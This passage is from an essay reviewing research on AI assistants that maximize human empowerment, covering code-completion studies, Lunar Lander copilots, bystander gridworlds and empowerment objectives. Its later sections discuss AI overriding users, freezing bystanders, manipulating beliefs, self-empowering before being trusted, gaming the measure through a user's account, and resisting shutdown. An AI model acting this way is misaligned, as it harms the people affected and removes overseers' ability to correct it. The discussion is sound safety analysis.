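The cutoff does not always fall where there is a real choice to make. If every token has a probability of 0.97, the product drops below 0.80 at the eighth token, so the suggestion ends after seven even though the eighth is as predictable as the rest.

Ellis and colleagues derive the rule from effective empowerment in two steps. They first drop the look-ahead by setting γ to 0, so that only the programmer's next token X matters. They then replace its mutual information with the future text Y by an upper bound:

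$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)\le H(X).$$

H(X) is the entropy of the next token, meaning the uncertainty about it given the code so far. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that would remain if the later text were known. The method estimates H(X) from a single sample, as the negative log probability of the token the programmer wrote. Ellis and colleagues call this a rough approximation.

The bound is tighter in their formal model than they suggest. The programmer can add text but never delete it, so the later text always contains the token just typed. H(X | Y) is therefore zero, and the bound is exact. But this also exposes a weakness in the measure, because every surprising token counts as influence even if nothing depends on it. Whether to call a variable "total" or "result" can be as hard to predict as whether to sort a list, and Empower would leave both choices to the programmer for that reason.

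Dropping the look-ahead seems to do less harm here than in the gridworld, because as soon as the assistant writes the predictable text, the person no longer has to.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a large language model in the programmer's role. The assistants were three smaller models, trained on the programmer model's own attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems. The baselines were the same smaller models without this training, and versions trained to continue the same programs for 10, 20 or a random number of tokens.

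The test used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competition problems. In the table, "solved" is the share of problems for which the final program passed every test, and "accepted" is the share of suggestions the simulated programmer took. The last column shows results for an untrained model whose suggestions stop at 10 tokens.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved, Empower | Solved, best baseline | Accepted, Empower | Accepted, untrained, 10 tokens |
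|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 67.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 63.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% | 31.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 59.7% |

Empower solved the most problems in all six pairings, though its lead in the fifth was only about one standard error. With the larger Llama model as programmer, however, short suggestions from the untrained model were accepted more often but led to fewer correct programs. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same problem with Copilot, its commercial code-completion tool. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour many short, simple suggestions.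 It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Ellis and colleagues therefore added a score that gives credit only for correct programs and reduces that credit for every token the programmer had to read or write, weighting written tokens five times as heavily as read ones. Empower came first on that score too, in all six pairings.

The tables compare the assistants with each other but not with a programmer working alone, so they don't show how much any assistant helped. The set-up also made the simulated programmers rely on their assistants. Each programmer could type at most 10 tokens in each of 50 rounds, so they had to accept suggestions to write any solution longer than 500 tokens.

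The 2025 abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a trained baseline, but that figure is hard to recover from the results. Averaged over the three assistants, the gains over the trained baselines range from about 90% to 120%, depending on the baseline and the simulated programmer. The largest gain in any single pairing is 191%. Empower still roughly doubled the trained baselines' success rate on average, which is a strong result.

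### Eighteen people

The user study is more interesting because it tested an empowerment assistant with real people. Eighteen participants each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking across a grid with squares of lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes on the problem alone and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was Llama 3.1 8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training and with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens.

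| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

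Fourteen of 18 people preferred Empower (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test, which checks only for a preference for Empower; a two-sided test, which also checks for the opposite preference, would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The difference in acceptance rates was significant, but people accepted fewer than one in ten suggestions from either assistant.

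People accepted more suggestions in total from the untrained model, about 21 each against about 17 from Empower, because it made so many more. It also showed them roughly three times as much suggested text. People seem to have liked Empower because it interrupted them less. They deleted fewer characters with Empower, which fits this explanation, but its suggestions were half as long, so there was less to delete.

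The strict stopping rule explains less of Empower's quietness than one might expect. The simulations used a cutoff of 0.80, but the study used one in sixteen, or about 0.06, after people in a pilot tended to prefer a looser setting. In the earlier example, an assistant with this lower cutoff would also write the fourth token, which had a probability of only 0.3. The assistant people liked therefore guessed at some of their choices, and can hardly be described as completing only the obvious.

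The choice of baseline limits the study more than its size does. The baseline is an untrained model with a fixed cap, so almost any sensible training in when to stop might have beaten it. Commercial assistants learn when to stop from their users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the code editor Cursor trains its completion model on the suggestions people accept and reject. In a simplified version of the scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. Showing a suggestion then has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

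Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than its baseline and had a 31% higher acceptance rate. These figures and Cursor's are measured against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that training on preferences can also teach an assistant to make fewer suggestions. Empower needs no users to learn from, whereas Cursor's model draws on more than 400 million requests a day, so a developer without that traffic has a good reason to try Empower. It is still unknown whether people would prefer it to a model trained on their own choices.

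Another competing approach is to train a model to draw out what the user wants over the course of a conversation. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *CollabLLM*. In a test with 201 people, their model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The tasks and baselines differ from Empower's, but the result is evidence against the assumption that questions mostly hinder users.

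*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. The new abstract keeps the 78% preference, its p-value and the 31% higher acceptance rate, but omits the 192% gain, the simulated programmers and the 38% drop in suggestions. Its evidence for Empower now comes only from the 18 participants.

### From a line of code to a whole task

Programmers increasingly hand whole tasks to AI agents, which carry them out on their own. InfoQ (2026) reports that in March 2025 Cursor still had 2.5 times as many tab completion users as agent users. Use has since shifted towards agents, and the company has rebuilt its interface around managing several of them at once.

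Empower's stopping rule cannot be used unchanged for this kind of work. Even if every token had a probability of 0.999, the product of the probabilities would fall below 0.80 after about 220 tokens, a small fraction of what an agent writes in an afternoon. A looser cutoff would only postpone the problem, because the product shrinks with length whether or not there is anything to decide. The rule would have to apply to decisions, such as which database to use or whether to change a public interface, and that would require a way to recognize them. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an agent could take the actions a person would predictably take and leave the rest to that person, but their tests covered only competition problems.

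Standard measures of agents don't help much in judging this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organization METR, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled professional. The tasks are deliberately self-contained and well specified, but METR notes that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unspoken knowledge and familiarity with the existing code. In that kind of work, an agent has to choose between stopping to let the person decide and deciding for them. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026) proposes a more suitable measure, which is how much an agent's usefulness increases as the person puts in more effort. In its case studies and simulations, leading agents often did poorly when the work took several rounds of exchange. An agent trained for empowerment ought to do well on it, since it should leave room for the person's effort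 to affect the result.

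## How maximizing human empowerment can go wrong

### Giving up options on purpose

People often want to give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family deciding to have a child. Parents have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, and an assistant that counted those lost choices might work against the decision. Myers and colleagues think this kind of conflict is perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment. Effective empowerment reduces the conflict because it doesn't count holidays the family would never have taken, but the score would still fall if they gave up things they actually do.

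Du and colleagues encountered a version of the problem in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They added a copilot, a program that could override the player's commands. It was not given the flags' positions, but it received the player's last 20 commands and a reward for landing in the right place. One version had only this reward, while the other also received a bonus for the player's empowerment.

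The bonus was a rough estimate. In the gridworld, Du and colleagues had counted distinct outcomes, but a spacecraft's position varies continuously, so almost every outcome is distinct and a count is not informative. Instead, they simulated ten random flights from the current state and measured the variance, or spread, of the final positions.

Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, and found parts of the game easier with it. The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft, though it gave the player somewhat less sideways control. But the bonus had a weight of only 0.001. When Du and colleagues made the weight too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered in the air.

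A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper explained why the estimate might discourage landing. Near the landing site, more of the random flights end in the same place, so the variance falls just as the player is about to succeed. The reviewer also noted that the copilot earned a reward for landing and could pick up clues about the site from the player's commands. The study is therefore good evidence that a little empowerment can improve an assistant already pursuing the task, but much weaker evidence that empowerment could replace the task as the assistant's objective.

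The same reviewer described a different failure, in which noise is counted as control. Someone who crosses the road at a pedestrian crossing almost certainly reaches the other side, while someone who jaywalks might end up in many places, because a car might hit them. A wheelchair that maximized variance would therefore jaywalk. Mutual information avoids this failure, because if traffic determines where the person ends up, their actions carry no information about it, however widely the outcomes are spread. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes similar noise everywhere. The objection about landing would still apply if empowerment were measured correctly, because a craft in the air really can reach more places than one on the ground.

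Stephen Zhao generalized the objection in an online discussion. People sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, as when tourists book trips in deep-sea submarines or protesters have themselves tied to trees. An assistant that maximizes their empowerment has a reason to stop them. Zhao took the hovering copilot as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximize.

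Zhao was replying to Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), which argues that a safe AI has little need to learn human values in detail if it empowers people. Cannell answered that the game is too short to test the idea. If fuel were limited, a crash were fatal and the pilot had years of work to do after landing, hovering would soon use up the pilot's options, and landing would best preserve them.

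An experiment that Cannell cites supports this reply. Franzmeyer and colleagues had an assistant maximize the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. When the assistant looked only a short way ahead, it blocked the leader from entering a tunnel with few options inside. When it looked further ahead, it let the leader through to a large reward at the end.

However, a longer horizon helps only if giving up options now leads to more options later. Landing before the fuel runs out does this, but having a child may never do so, and an expensive dinner hardly ever does. Zhao points out that with a long enough horizon, the assistant would never let anyone spend their money. Cannell accepts that long horizons favour saving over spending and suggests using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. This compromise is sensible, but it requires some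 of the inference that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Other people in the room

An assistant can also increase one person's control by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. Each grid contained a simulated user, an assistant that helped the user, and a simulated bystander with goals of their own. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal cell and received a new goal on arrival, with boxes and walls in their way.

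One assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with it. Neither accounted for the bystander. After training the assistants, the researchers compared the bystander's influence over the next three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, out of 100 for each set of abilities.

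| What the assistant could do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are significant. So empowerment did no worse than goal inference by this measure, and with more capable assistants it did much better.

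The percentages count any loss of influence, however small, so we would expect bystanders' measured influence to fall in about half the layouts even if the assistant made no real difference to them. The rates of 27% and 31% mean that most bystanders had at least as much influence as they would have had beside a random assistant. This is a low standard, because a random assistant also pushes boxes into people's way.

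The last row is the most striking because the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly froze the bystander, for three steps each time, when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant estimated the user's influence by simulating futures in which the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

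If that explanation is right, the restraint came from how the researchers estimated empowerment, and the objective itself provides no such protection. An assistant that could predict exactly when a bystander would block the user might well find freezing worthwhile.

The empowerment assistant also did harm that the goal-inferring one did not. In one layout, where it could push boxes but not pull them back, it pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and both assistants left them there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and moving the box would not have helped the user.

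An obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. Maximizing only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's in 106 of these, which is much stronger evidence of a problem than the percentages in the table. Including the bystander in the objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer.

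We should expect the user to lose something if the assistant had been helping them at someone else's expense. The harder problem is deciding how much each person should count. Equal weights seem fair for two strangers in a corridor, but less fair for a patient and a visitor who wants to get past the patient's care robot. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take.

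Someone could also use the method to disempower people deliberately. Myers and colleagues warn that changing the sign of the objective would produce an assistant that minimizes a chosen person's influence, and that someone might use it against political opponents. The method doesn't require knowing what a person wants, which makes it convenient for obstructing strangers as well as helping them.

### Influence without judgement

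Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence future states, but it doesn't account for whether their beliefs are true or their values are their own. Suppose an assistant wrongly convinces someone that their partner is plotting against them, and they end the relationship. Their decision changes the future as much as a well-informed one would have, so their empowerment is no lower.

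*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, though it uses "disempowerment" in a different sense from Yang and colleagues. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it risks giving the user a distorted picture of reality, leading them to value judgements that are not really theirs, or getting them to act against their own values. Severe potential appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and it may not have led to harm in those. But so many people use these systems that even a low rate could affect many of them.

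Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. Training an assistant on people's approval could therefore make the problem worse, and training on empowerment would not directly correct it.

The best reply on behalf of empowerment is that people with false beliefs tend to lose control in the end. Someone who believes that the left door leads to the right-hand room won't get where they want to go, and someone who falls out with everyone they know will have fewer people to turn to. An assistant that maximizes control over a long enough period therefore has some reason to keep people well informed. But this reply covers only beliefs that eventually reduce a person's influence, so it doesn't address flattery that leaves them just as influential, or a change in what they value.

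A forum member replying to Cannell's post asked how the formula would handle an AI that spends Monday brainwashing someone to be more power-hungry. From Tuesday on, the person is better at acquiring resources, so the change looks like an improvement. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than humans could create wealth for the person more effectively by doing the work itself. That may be true, but then the AI avoids brainwashing the person only because it is inefficient. An assistant that respected the person's values would have a reason not to brainwash them even if it worked well.

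### An AI that empowers itself first

These problems matter more as assistants become more capable, and Cannell's argument is about AI that surpasses humans. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same things along the way, such as knowledge, resources and their own survival. Cannell infers that if an AI secures these things for people, it will serve their long-term values, whatever those turn out to be. On this view, an altruistic AI could be almost identical to a selfish one, except that it maximizes our empowerment instead of its own.

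Cannell accepts that, by the same reasoning, an altruistic AI would also begin by empowering itself, because a more powerful AI can do more for people later. In its early stages it would look very much like a selfish AI, and we couldn't reliably tell the two apart by their words or actions. Cannell suggests examining the internal workings of such systems and testing them in simulated worlds, where the difference might show up sooner.

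This is a serious weakness in the proposal because people would have to let the AI gain power before they could be confident that it would use that power for them. By the time its behaviour showed whether it would, they might no longer be able to stop it. Cannell also argues that corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction and shutdown, is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective. But the examples of the family, the bystander and the misled user suggest that human empowerment is at least partly the wrong objective. Cannell acknowledges that an AI empowering a few specific people might seek to end reproduction, though he thinks this would not hold for an AI that empowers humanity as a whole.

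A more modest aim would be to preserve the control people already have. An AI that did this reliably would leave them time to correct its other mistakes, and they would not have to decide what the best future looks like. The AI would also have less reason to seize power on their behalf.

An AI that maximizes human empowerment must still distinguish the human from everything else in the world. In a gridworld, the designer labels the human and lists their actions. Outside a gridworld, an AI might treat every message sent from someone's account as that person's action. It could then raise their apparent empowerment by giving the account more influence, even if the AI was writing the messages. A very capable assistant would probably discover this shortcut, though a weak one might never do so.

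### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham proposed a different measure of power in 2025, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* followed in August 2026. Their approach counts how many goals a person could attain, allowing for the mistakes that real people make. It gives extra weight to those with the least power, and the assistant maximizes the result only softly. In simplified notation, the 2025 measure is

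$$X_h=\sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta},\qquad U=-\Big(\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

V_h(g) is the probability that person h would attain goal g if they had that goal, given how the assistant behaves. X_h raises each of these probabilities to the power ζ and adds the results over all the goals the person might have. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable options. With ζ = 2, one goal the person is certain to attain contributes 1, while two goals with even chances contribute only 0.25 each.

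U combines everyone's power at one moment, and the assistant tries to keep U high over time. Suppose ξ and η are both 1, and a user and a bystander each have a power of 2, so U is −1. If the assistant raised the user's power to 4 by cutting the bystander's to 1, U would fall to −1.25. If it raised the user's power to 4 without changing the bystander's, U would rise to −0.75. A larger ξ makes the assistant less likely to reduce one person's power to raise another's, and a larger η gives more weight to the times when people have the least power.

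An assistant that maximizes softly chooses higher-scoring actions more often but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one. This guards against errors in the measure, since the action with the highest score may be the one whose score is most inaccurate.

Counting goals fixes several faults of mutual information. A predictable person no longer scores zero, because the measure includes what they could have attained if they had wanted something else. The measure also depends on what the person's words mean. Suppose the assistant has time to clear only one of two doors. If it clears whichever door the person names, the person can reach either room, and with ζ = 2 their power is 2. If it picks a door at random, their power is 0.5. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect an assistant that maximizes this measure to follow instructions and to ask for confirmation when the stakes justify it.

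They derive corrigibility in much the same way. If people can redirect the assistant or switch it off, they can attain goals they otherwise couldn't, so resisting them would reduce their power. This is more promising than Cannell's view, because deferring to people becomes part of what the assistant maximizes. But it still doesn't guarantee corrigibility, because an assistant that expected to do a great deal of good might calculate that people would lose more power by switching it off than by losing the ability to switch it off.

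An assistant that maximizes this measure may also delay choices that close off other options. A pilot can attain fewer goals after landing than before, so a copilot has a reason to put off the landing. Always preventing it would lower the pilot's power, though, because being on the ground is one of the goals a pilot might have. Which effect is stronger depends on how the assistant weighs the present against the future.

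An assistant that maximizes empowerment has no incentive to manipulate someone into adopting a goal that is easier to satisfy, because the objective counts every possible goal, whichever one the person holds. That also means the objective doesn't penalize the assistant if the person's values change for bad reasons.

The evidence for these behaviours comes from mathematical analysis and small simulated examples. To calculate the measure, an assistant needs a model of the world, a model of how people make mistakes, and a set of goals people might have. The assistant may neglect something people care about if that set is too narrow, or spend effort on goals nobody would have if it is too broad. No one has yet tested with real people whether an assistant trained this way would let a family have a child, leave a bystander's path clear, or switch off when asked.
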